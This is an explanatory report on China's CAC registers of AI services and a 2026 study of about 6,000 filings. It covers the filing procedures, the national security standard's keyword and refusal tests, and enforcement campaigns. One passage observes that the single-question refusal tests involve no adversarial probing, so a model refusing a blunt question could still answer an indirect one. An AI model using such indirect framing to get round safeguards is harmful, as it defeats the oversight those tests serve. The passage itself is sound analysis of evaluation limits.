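# The January 2026 study of China's generative AI filings: what 6,000 records show

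## What did the study claim, and what is the register behind it?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, keeps registers of the AI services that companies and other organisations offer to people in the country. It has published entries in batches since August 2022. An entry can be for a chatbot, an app that dubs videos in a synthetic voice or a bank's automated assistant, and it names the organisation responsible. Officials set up the registers to control what goes online, but researchers have since also used them as a rough census of the Chinese AI industry.

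In January 2026 Zilan Qian published *China's AI Landscape* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It analyses more than 6,000 of China's generative AI filings, updated through November 2025. Qian is a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab and holds an Oxford master's degree in the social science of the internet. A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the work, and Qian thanks the centre for leaving the research editorially independent. The study challenges a common picture of great-power competition between the United States and China. The Oxford China Policy Lab says its research aims to reduce the global risks of that competition.

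In the picture Qian opposes, Chinese AI is a "government-backed sprint" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, with the whole country running against the leading American laboratories. If that were right, one would expect state companies and state laboratories to do much of the building, and the best developers to be chasing much the same goal. One would also expect the industry's geography to follow some national design. Qian reads the records differently on each count:

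- Private companies, rather than the state, lead both the development of models and their deployment.
- The leading developers specialise in different products and markets instead of all scaling up general-purpose language models.
- Local governments, which compete for AI companies with subsidies, shape where the industry grows.

The article's headline calls the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan", but the text is milder. Qian describes a hybrid in which neither central planning nor the market alone decides what happens, and says outright that none of this means China isn't building powerful AI.

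After the Chinese company DeepSeek startled foreign investors and officials with its models, the research firm Trivium China compiled register data in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* to show what else was under development. Qian's table of generative AI services builds partly on that work. Also in January 2026, WIRED ran a feature by Yi-Ling Liu on the same registers, "Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom", which used Trivium's data as well. Because Qian's study and the WIRED feature share some data, any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

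### Why there are public lists at all

The CAC polices online content, reviews companies' transfers of data abroad and writes binding rules for internet services. Its main instrument here is *beian* (备案), roughly "putting on record", which has long been part of Chinese administration, as Pi, Li and Singh (2026) explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. Websites in mainland China already need a similar record. A 2021 policy document extended the practice to algorithms. Under it, regulators were to punish severely any unlawful use of algorithms that the filings revealed.

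The register is primarily a tool for supervision, and publication is something of a by-product. A company submits a long file, including an assessment of its own security risks, but the public sees only the name and type of the algorithm, the organisation, the product, its purpose and an official number. The CAC periodically releases these entries as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them has to download the batches and combine them by hand. Pi and colleagues compare this with the British register of algorithms used by government bodies. Anyone can search that register online, but no official reviews the entries before a system goes into use. They conclude that the Chinese design puts administrative control ahead of public transparency.

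The register is useful for counting companies because they have stronger reasons to file than to answer most voluntary surveys. A firm that doesn't file may be unable to launch, and it risks fines or the removal of its app. Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores now ask for an algorithm's official number before they list a new product.

The registers are based on rules that the CAC issued, some of them jointly with other ministries. These rules rank below national laws but still bind companies. The Chinese government's legislative plan for 2023 included a draft of a general AI law (Latham & Watkins, 2023), but the legislature had not passed one when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveyed the field in October 2026. Three sets of CAC rules took effect within a year and a half, each in response to a different technology, which is why there are several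 overlapping lists today.

### Recommendation algorithms (2022)

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, cover software that decides what a user sees or what a worker does next. The law firm Han Kun's guide to China's AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), gives everyday examples: the feed that picks the next short video, the order of search results, and the products a shopping site recommends. The rules require apps to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they forbid sellers to use a customer's tastes and buying habits to charge unreasonably different prices. They also address dispatching software that creates dangerous working conditions for delivery drivers.

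These provisions included a duty to file, which attracted little notice when the rules came out, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022). In August 2022 the CAC published its first list of thirty algorithms, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. This list began what most English-language writers call the algorithm registry.

Only services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" have to appear in the register. All three sets of rules use this phrase, but none explicitly defines it. In practice officials apply it to any AI service that the general public can reach, so "public-facing service" is a fair equivalent. That includes a chatbot that anyone can download, but not a program that only a carmaker's own engineers can open. Products meant only for business customers are a grey area. In an earlier ChinaTalk article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*,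 Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, relays industry anecdotes in which officials counted such products.

The recommendation rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file. Bit Wise takes this as a sign that the drafters intended a simple notice rather than a licence. Scrutiny became much closer after generative AI arrived.

### Deep synthesis (2023)

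The CAC and two other ministries issued the next rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", a legal category for algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Typical examples are an app that reads a script aloud in an artificial voice and a virtual pop idol. The drafters were worried about fakery. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the rules required providers to watermark what their systems made, respect people's rights in their own likeness, and keep out content that could harm the "nation's image".

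The filing duty carried over almost unchanged, but the rules now separate a "service provider", which offers a product to users, from a "technical supporter", which supplies the technology to other businesses. A company can be both, so one model can have two records. Baidu, the search company, has one filing for the app and website of its ERNIE model and another for the ERNIE products it sells to business clients.

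The first deep synthesis list came out in June 2023. The category includes text generation, so it also covered chatbots, and most generative AI models have since passed through it. The algorithm registry began with video feeds and search rankings, but by November 2025 it consisted mostly of generative AI. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by that month. Generative AI services for users made up 67.3 per cent of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20 per cent. Qian uses the deep synthesis records and leaves out those for recommendation algorithms, which don't generate content.

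### Generative AI (2023)

The third set of rules, the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), has been in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with the agreement of six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for science, education and public security. They apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang find that the measures deal mainly with the safety and security of information content, which fits the exemption because internal tools don't publish content to the public.

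Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires public-facing services to undergo a security assessment, but for filing it only refers to the existing procedure in the 2022 recommendation rules. In practice, the CAC created a second, more demanding procedure, in which officials test a model before its launch. This procedure has its own national list, dating from April 2024, which the CAC's central office compiles from its provincial branches' announcements of the services they have dealt with.

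Entries reach this newer list by two routes, and the Chinese names for them are easy to confuse. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, keeps them apart:

| Term | Who needs it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Filing (备案) | The provider of a public-facing service built on its own model or on one it has modified. The application goes through the provincial office to the central CAC. | A company trains a language model and opens a chatbot to the public. |
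| Registration (登记) | The provider of a public-facing application that directly calls a model already on file. Local officials handle it. | A bank adds an assistant to its app and gets the answers from another company's filed model. |

Chinese officials also use the word 备案 for entries in the older algorithm registry. A chatbot may well have an "algorithm filing" there and a separate filing under the Interim Measures. Below, "filing" on its own means one under the Interim Measures.

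The CAC counts filings and registrations separately, but English-language reports do not always make this clear. At the end of 2025, the newer list held 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 filings and 46 registrations followed in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) put the cumulative total of "compliant AI services" at 988 by the end of June. That figure can only refer to filings, since filings and registrations together had already passed 1,100 six months earlier.

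Qian draws on both systems. The study's "DSA dataset" holds the deep synthesis algorithm records, and its "AIGC dataset" (for AI-generated content) follows the list under the Interim Measures. That list had fewer than 1,200 entries at the end of 2025, so most of the 6,000 records must come from the algorithm registry. Each row in the registry records an algorithm in a particular use, so one model can have several rows.

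## How does an AI service get onto the register?

How closely a service has been checked depends on which list it is in. Suppose a ten-person company in Chengdu downloads Qwen, a language model that Alibaba publishes for anyone to use, trains it further on Sichuan recipes and wants to offer the result to the public as a cooking chatbot. Even though nobody at the company expects users to ask about politics, the chatbot needs an entry in the algorithm registry, which is mostly paperwork. It then needs a filing under the Interim Measures, for which officials try out the chatbot themselves before it opens.

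Bit Wise gives the fullest account of how this works in practice, based on official documents and interviews between April and June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points. They also said the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing, so one company couldn't rely on another's experience to predict its own. Some details have probably changed since, but later accounts give much the same outline.

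### The algorithm filing

The company starts with the older registry. It fills in an online form with its name, the kind of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. It attaches its own assessment of the algorithm and the text it proposes for publication. Bit Wise's sources called this step relatively easy and largely a formality. Many companies stop there, because officials don't treat their product as public-facing.

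Until recently the company would have used a website that the CAC ran for algorithms alone. On 9 November 2026 the CAC shut that site and a separate one for blockchain services, and opened a single system that takes filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. In its notice, the CAC said it wanted to make filing more standardised and to make it easier for companies and the public to submit and look up filing information online. The notice is only a few lines long and mentions no change in who must file or what they must submit. The online lookup may matter more to researchers than the merger of the systems. If it covers the old entries too, they may no longer have to combine Word files to search them.

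### The generative AI filing

Anyone can download the cooking chatbot, so the algorithm filing isn't enough. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how the next stage begins. Some said that companies apply on their own initiative, others that the CAC always asks them to, once the algorithm filing is complete. Either way the company has to put together a thick file, which includes:

- a report in which it assesses the security of its own service;
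- the agreement that users accept;
- the rules for its annotators, the people who label or correct examples for the model to learn from;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- a set of test questions.

The self-assessment report alone is more than a hundred pages long, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article on businesses that help companies through the process. One seller of these services told the writer that the paperwork can exceed 500 pages in some industries.

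The company also creates test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, so that officials can question the chatbot before the public can. No official document explains what they ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the content of the answers matters most. According to ChinaTalk, for example, the model should not call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.

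If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and resubmits it, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer remarked that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can keep trying, though some may have to do so for a long time.

It is less clear which office decides what. Some sources told Bit Wise that the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. Once the central CAC has cleared the application, the provincial office announces the service on its WeChat account, and the central office adds it to the national list at the next update. The cooking chatbot can then open to the public. Officials stay in touch with the company afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms.

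The CAC publishes only completed filings, so outsiders cannot count the applications that are stuck or abandoned. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily been turned away, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and, as Bit Wise points out, may never have meant to put them online.

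### What the security standard requires

Much of the file follows a detailed technical standard. English-language accounts often cite the February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. A full national standard now covers the same subject. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters worked from the 2024 document, which the preface doesn't formally withdraw. A national standard ranks higher, though, so a company preparing a file today would presumably work from the newer text.

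The national standard is "recommended", so it does not legally bind companies. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected that the standard might become binding in practice, because applicants have to show the authorities how they comply. According to its introduction, the final version supports filing, registration and testing. The organisations that drafted it include companies that have to meet it, such as Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

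At its centre is a list of 31 risks in five groups. The standard sets minimum numbers of blocked keywords and test questions for each risk, and the minimums show where its priorities lie:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
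| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | None | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in a medical or financial service | None | 20 |

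The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company has to update it every week. The standard requires the list to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, although ChinaTalk describes it as covering all 31. The minimums for those 17 add up to 2,500 keywords, so the cooking company can decide how to allocate most of the rest.

**Training data.** Before the company collects recipes from an online forum, it must check a random sample of the forum's content. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not collect from the forum. It samples again after collection, with the same 5 per cent limit, and then filters everything it has kept. The standard's appendix describes two further checks for the finished data. In the first, people review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or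 images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. In the second, software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean.

The company must also be able to show where its data came from, with licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, and users' permission for any conversations it trains on. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that officials would struggle to enforce the rules on data origin and intellectual property. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who writes as L-Squared, has argued that a company could train on forbidden data and hide it.

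To test the finished model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and refreshes it every month. It draws at least 1,000 questions for a test graded by people and at least 1,000 for a test graded by software. In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, of which up to one answer in ten could be unacceptable. The standard also requires the company to screen what users type in and to employ staff who monitor the service.

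The company needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each to test what the model refuses. One set contains questions the model should refuse, on the political and discriminatory themes of the first two groups, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those in the test. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those in the test. This limit stops a developer from passing by training a model to refuse every question about China.

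The requirements are somewhat looser for specialised products. The cooking company, for example, may leave history out of the questions its chatbot should answer, but it must then add history to the questions the chatbot should refuse. In practice, the chatbot must either discuss Chinese history acceptably or almost always decline to discuss it.

As Bit Wise pointed out about the draft, these tests consist of single questions and answers, and don't require anyone to try to trick the model. A chatbot that refuses a blunt question about 1989 could pass and still answer a user who asks indirectly. The final standard does require companies to watch for malicious inputs once a service is running. The list of risks is also narrower than Western debates about AI safety might suggest. The 2024 document had advised developers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy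 themselves or help to make biological weapons. The draft national standard dropped that passage, and the final version doesn't name any of these dangers among its 31 risks.

The company runs all these tests itself or pays another firm to run them. Officials also run their own tests, which may be stricter. NetEase, a Chinese internet company that sells compliance services, has reported that provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and reach a refusal rate of 97 per cent. These figures may be too high, since NetEase earns money from companies that worry about passing. But the Wall Street Journal, according to ChinaTalk, reported even larger question banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

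The same standard covers models that run on a phone instead of a server. The phone must carry its own keyword filter, which updates whenever the device goes online. In July 2026 the CAC announced completed filings for seven such services, including Apple's, Samsung's and Huawei's, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI digest.

### Apps that borrow a filed model

A museum in Xi'an might add a guide to its app. When a visitor asks about a bronze vessel, the app sends the question to a model that another company has already filed and displays the reply. The museum would need only a registration, because it hasn't trained or altered a model.

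Foreign businesses can also use the registration route. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, a company that sells help with such procedures, says a foreign firm's app, website or connected device will probably need only a registration if it directly uses a filed model. However, AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says the full filing applies to models that a company develops, fine-tunes or deploys independently. On that reading, a museum that downloaded Qwen and ran it unchanged on its own servers would need the full filing.

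Qian's "deployment" category includes both apps that call another company's model and open models that an organisation installs locally without changing them, so a deployment in the study is not always a registration in the legal sense.

For a time, it was unclear whether a company could build on a foreign model. The 2024 technical document required providers who relied on someone else's model to choose one already on file. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still file successfully if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough and met the other requirements. The draft national standard removed the clause, but the registration route is still open only to services that use a filed model.

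### How long it takes and what it costs

Qian puts the review at two to three months for deployments and two to five months for newly developed models. ChinaTalk also gives two to five months for a full filing. One agent told its writer to allow 15 working days for the documents and then roughly four months for the CAC, depending on the province. An applicant who fails at the end may have to start over, which could extend the process to a year.

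To find out about prices, the writer searched Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, for sellers of "AI evaluation testing" and contacted several, posing as a student start-up at Peking University that had fine-tuned Qwen. They quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) for the full generative AI filing and noticeably less for filing a recommendation algorithm. The agent writes the application and deals with the regulator, while the customer remains responsible for fixing the model. Some agents promised a full refund if the CAC rejected the application, and others offered to keep revising it until it passed.

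These are asking prices from a handful of chats, and they seemed negotiable. The sellers also had good reason to make the process sound difficult. When the writer asked whether a start-up could file on its own, they usually told him how complex the process was. Still, the range gives a rough idea of the cost, which is negligible for Alibaba. For the cooking company, the months of waiting would probably hurt more than the fee, since a product can go out of date in the meantime. A successful filing can also lead to local government subsidies worth many times the agent's fee.

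This burden may change what companies choose to build. Because the hurdles are much higher for products aimed at the public, Bit Wise suggested that some firms might focus on business customers, or launch abroad while they waited for approval at home. Neither choice would be very visible in the registers.

### Is it a notification or a licence?

Two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy differ on whether this system mostly records what companies release or lets the state decide which models the public may use. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before they launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

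The wording of the rules supports Zhang's view, since the Interim Measures refer to filing and rely for the procedure on earlier rules that let companies file after launch. The 2024 interviews, however, support Sheehan's, at least for public-facing generative AI. The lawyers say that officials get access to a chatbot before its release, test it, send it back for more training and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. A company in that position needs permission to launch, even though the law calls the process filing. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the two sources are not fully independent, but the evidence comes from lawyers describing their own clients' cases.

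Zhang's description still fits other parts of the system well. The algorithm filing is close to a notification, and the provider of an app that calls a filed model deals only with local officials. Even the full filing lacks some features one would expect of a licence, such as a formal refusal or a published record of rejected applicants.

The process may also have become easier since. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC could not keep up with applications and was thinking of reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost to companies. But the later estimates from Qian and ChinaTalk, of two to five months, suggest the full review remained slow.

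Most of the study's 6,000 records come from the algorithm registry, so they show little more than that a company completed its paperwork. Only the full filings under the Interim Measures, which are far fewer, show that officials tested the model and approved it.

### What happens to services that don't comply

The filings give a good count of AI services only if companies fear the consequences of not filing. On 30 April 2026 the CAC opened a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. It mostly targeted content, such as disinformation and low-grade "digital swill", but the agency also promised to check whether large models had been registered as required, as reported in Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

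The CAC released the results of the first phase on 6 July. Its statement, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products that broke the rules. The CAC said it had also removed over six million pieces of content, acted against more than 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open datasets.

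The statement's single total of 14,000 products covers more than missing filings and registrations. The CAC listed those first among the phase's targets, but the same phase covered weak content filters, the deliberate poisoning of AI systems' data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The statement's verb, 处置, is also broad and could cover an order to fix a fault as well as the removal of an app.

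The campaign's second phase turned to AI-generated content, including fake disaster footage, impersonations of public figures and disturbing cartoons aimed at children. By 2 September the authorities had dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). In one case the CAC publicised, AI agents on several platforms had pornographic material in their cover images, introductions and conversations. Operators who refused to correct such faults faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

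Enforcement seems to have grown. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that the first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The 2026 figure is four times as high, though the two campaigns had somewhat different targets and there were probably more products to inspect. App stores also do some of the enforcement. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a check for generative AI filings and labels to its review of new apps, which would stop an unfiled chatbot before regulators knew about it.

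The total of 14,000 is also more than twice the number of entries that Pi and colleagues found in the algorithm registry in November 2025. The two figures count different things, since an AI agent on somebody else's platform may not need a separate entry. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a lot of Chinese AI reaches the public without one.

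## What was counted, and what do the records leave out?

Qian sorted the records into two datasets, one from each register that covers generative AI. Most of the article's argument is based on the smaller dataset, which is less than a fifth the size of the other.

### The two datasets

The AIGC dataset follows the list under the Interim Measures. Each row records a public-facing service, the organisation that offers it, the place and the date, or as Qian puts it, "who is building what, where, and when". The official numbers on the list already contain much of this information. For example, a mathematics model from TAL, an education company, is numbered Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, which combines the place, the product and what appears to be the approval date.

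Qian then separates development from deployment. An organisation develops a model if it trains one from scratch or fine-tunes (further trains on new examples) an open one. It deploys a model if it offers one it hasn't changed.

Development is therefore a broad category. It covers both DeepSeek, which trains its own models, and the cooking company in Chengdu that adapts Qwen to Sichuan recipes. A record does not show how much work went into the model. In April 2025 Trivium China found 971 records that used the term "large model", and made an informed guess that most were for lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama. If that is right, much of the development in the registers consists of adapting a few models that other companies built.

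Some rows in the DSA dataset, which comes from the older algorithm registry, cover quite narrow uses. Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, has one record for a general-purpose model that handles several kinds of media and another for an algorithm that generates dance videos. Alibaba's office app, DingTalk, has a record for an algorithm that writes the minutes of video calls.

These rows also show whether a company filed as a service provider or a technical supporter. The service providers in the CAC's first deep synthesis list mainly had apps for individual users, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*. Researchers can therefore use the filing type to make a fair guess at whether a product is for consumers or other businesses.

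Leaving out the recommendation algorithms has little effect on the study. By Pi and colleagues' count, all non-generative entries together made up about an eighth of the algorithm registry in November 2025, or some 740 entries.

### How the 6,000 records break down

The text of Qian's article gives one total for both datasets, but we can estimate the size of each from the CAC's figures. By 1 November 2025, 611 services had completed a filing and 306 applications a registration, 917 in all, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. If the AIGC dataset is about that size, the other 5,100 or so of the 6,000 records, roughly 85 per cent, must be deep synthesis records.

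This is an inference, but two other counts support it. Pi and colleagues' percentages imply about 5,080 generative entries in the algorithm registry that month, and adding the CAC's 917 gives almost exactly 6,000.

Trivium's figures support roughly the same conclusion. In April 2025 it had 3,739 records, of which 3,234 were for deep synthesis and 505 were from the newer list. The CAC released four more batches of deep synthesis records before the study's cut-off, the last on 6 November, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. For the deep synthesis total to reach about 5,080, those batches would have needed to average about 460 records. That is plausible, since the South China Morning Post reported that the three batches from April to August 2024 had 394, 492 and 487.

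Trivium also estimated that the registers were growing by 250 to 300 records a month. At that rate they would have held 5,500 to 5,850 records by November, slightly fewer than Qian's total. They would have needed to grow by about 320 a month to reach it.

Trivium's 505 records from the newer list probably include registrations as well as filings, which would explain why they exceed the official total of 346. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives that total as of 31 March, and it covers filings only. If Trivium did include registrations, there were about 159 of them in the spring, which fits the 233 that the CAC had counted by the end of June.

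### Which records support which claim

The headline figure of 6,000 suggests a broader base than any single finding has:

| Claim | Dataset | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies lead development and deployment | AIGC | About 900 |
| Leading developers specialise in different products | DSA, major developers only | Probably a few hundred |
| Local governments shape where the industry grows | AIGC, together with local subsidy programmes | About 900 |

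The first and third claims concern "development and deployment", the categories of the AIGC dataset. For the second claim, Qian uses the DSA dataset but looks only at the major developers. Qian discusses nine of them by name: Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI and Z.ai, which Trivium lists under its older name, Zhipu. In Trivium's table, these nine had 191 records across both registers in April 2025, about 5 per cent of all the records at the time. Alibaba and Tencent held 118 of the 191.

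The nine companies will have added more by November. Even so, well over 4,000 of the deep synthesis records are probably irrelevant to all three claims. They belong to thousands of lesser-known organisations with products such as voice changers and customer service bots.

The smaller dataset is better evidence for the first and third claims because most of its entries are for models that officials have tested. The 917 entries are also meant to be a complete list rather than a sample, so there is no sampling error, but a few misclassified entries could still change the results for a small category.

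There is less evidence for the second claim. DeepSeek and Moonshot had three records each in Trivium's data. Three records can show that a company concentrates on one product, but they can't show much about its strategy.

The third claim also needs evidence from outside the registers. The records show that filings cluster in a few provinces, but Qian draws on local governments' published subsidies to explain why.

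### One model, several records

A count of records can be far from a count of models, because one model can have several records. Bit Wise describes two deep synthesis filings for Baidu's ERNIE, one for consumer products and one for business products. Xinhua also lists ERNIE Bot among the services that had completed a filing under the Interim Measures. ERNIE therefore accounts for at least three of the 6,000 records, two in the DSA dataset and one in the AIGC dataset.

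The same thing happens with less famous models. Pengcheng National Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has a general-purpose model called PengCheng Mind. Trivium gives two official numbers for it, one in each register's format.

Qian says that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear as a single "DeepSeek" entry, but Trivium found three DeepSeek records. Both can be right if DeepSeek, like Baidu, has one entry on the newer list and two in the older registry.

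The rules require a company to file separately for each role and under each procedure, so none of these repeated records is a mistake. Trivium also warns of a few true duplicates, which it attributes to quirks in how the CAC registers algorithms. It found 2,353 different company names in its 3,739 records, but rounded that down to about 2,000 companies because large groups often file through several subsidiaries.

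The registers also omit much of the work on the models themselves, because they list model families rather than versions. An improved model usually gets no new entry. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-Coder and Kimi-K2. The ten appear in the registry as three entries: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The deep synthesis filings were supposed to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled, in 2022 and 2023.

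Repeated records and missing versions both tend to make developers look busier with products, and less concerned with the race for better models, than they are. A company that adds an AI assistant to each of five apps may gain five records, while one that spends the year training a much more capable successor to its main model may gain none. This is a problem for the claim that most leading developers specialise instead of scaling up general-purpose models, because the registers leave out the evidence for scaling up.

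### What never reaches the registers

The registers leave out companies' internal systems, non-public research such as military work, and whatever Chinese companies do abroad. Qian acknowledges this gap, which is the largest.

Some of these omissions could bias the results towards Qian's conclusions. An army laboratory or a ministry with its own internal model would be strong evidence of state involvement, but neither would have to file. The finding that private companies dominate therefore applies only to services for the public, where one would most expect them to dominate. Qian similarly points out that the records leave out highly specialised systems for a single client, so the share of AI that companies sell to other businesses is probably larger than the records suggest.

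Some records, though, cover models that don't seem to be public services. Trivium found one for the Guangming model, from a research institute of State Grid, the state-owned electricity company. The model reportedly helps to dispatch power and supports office staff. PetroChina's Kunlun model, for geological research and office tasks, also has a record. The companies may have planned wider uses or wanted the official approval for its own sake. Either way, a record doesn't prove that ordinary people can use a product.

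The records also leave out rejected and abandoned applications, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether small private firms give up more often than state-owned companies or whether some provinces' offices are harder to satisfy. Either pattern would affect the study's results on ownership and geography.

The CAC's totals may also include services that have closed, because they count every service that has ever completed the procedure. The rules provide for cancelling a filing, but neither Qian nor Trivium describes checking which products still work. Trivium writes of 3,739 tools "operating in China", but it is safer to read that figure as the number of records.

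Qian estimates that, because of the review, the dates in the records run about three months behind a product's actual development or launch. The CAC then publishes the deep synthesis records in batches, which came out about every two months in 2025. Data "updated through November 2025" therefore describe models that were mostly ready by the summer. The CAC has since released five more deep synthesis batches, the latest on 30 October 2026.

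Finally, the two open datasets contain ordinary errors. Qian says they "are not perfectly cleaned" and may miss some entries, and invites others to correct them. Part of the AIGC dataset comes from Trivium, which had added several columns of its own to the official information. Trivium identified state-affiliated organisations through bulk searches of government databases and used DeepSeek's model to assign each record to an industry. Qian then checked 500 of those assignments and found them fairly accurate. Such mistakes probably have little effect on broad totals, but they could have more effect on comparisons between small groups.

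### Why another count found 1,509 models

In July 2025, China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), citing a Xinhua report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, said that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models. That figure seems to fit neither register. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives 439 filings and 233 registrations at the end of June. The registrations are for apps that use somebody else's model, so the fairer comparison is with the 439 filings, and the conference's figure is more than three times as high.

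China Daily doesn't define "large model" or "released", so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. The most likely one is that a developer can release a model without offering the public a service in China. A university might publish a model for other researchers to download, or a company might build one for a single factory. The Interim Measures would not require a filing in either case. 36Kr had already reported such a gap in May 2024, when it estimated that fewer than half of the models it counted had completed a filing.

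The two counts may also treat versions differently. If the conference counted each of the ten releases that Qian names, they would add ten to its total but only three to the number of filings. A few developers that release many versions could therefore make the two counts differ widely.

The conference's figure of 1,509, however, is far below Trivium's 3,739, because most deep synthesis records are for something other than a large model. The 971 records that used the words "large model" in April come closer to the conference's figure. But companies wrote those descriptions of their own products, and one model could appear in more than one record.

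China Daily also reports that China has over 5,100 AI companies, while Trivium found 2,353 names in the registers a few months earlier. The two groups only partly overlap. A maker of AI chips may have nothing to file, and the registers include companies outside the AI industry, such as Yum China, which runs KFC's restaurants in China.

### What a count of records can measure

The records are good evidence of how many organisations want to offer generative AI to the Chinese public, where they registered it and roughly when the CAC approved it. They also show how far it has spread beyond the technology industry. They include a shopping assistant from IKEA and a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about the company's equipment manuals. Few surveys would find such products, especially in the thousands.

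The number of records a company has is poor evidence of how good its products are. NetEase, which has many apps, had 37 records in Trivium's data, while DeepSeek had three. Trivium concludes that a high number of records mostly reflects how many subsidiaries, apps and projects a company has.

To find the more serious developers, Trivium looked only at tools that companies offer to other businesses, which reduced the 3,739 records to 1,104, from about 650 companies. The reasoning is that a company with advanced technology will probably sell access to it, while one with only a consumer app has often built on another firm's model. This is a sensible first filter, but it is still a guess about quality based on a description of the customer.

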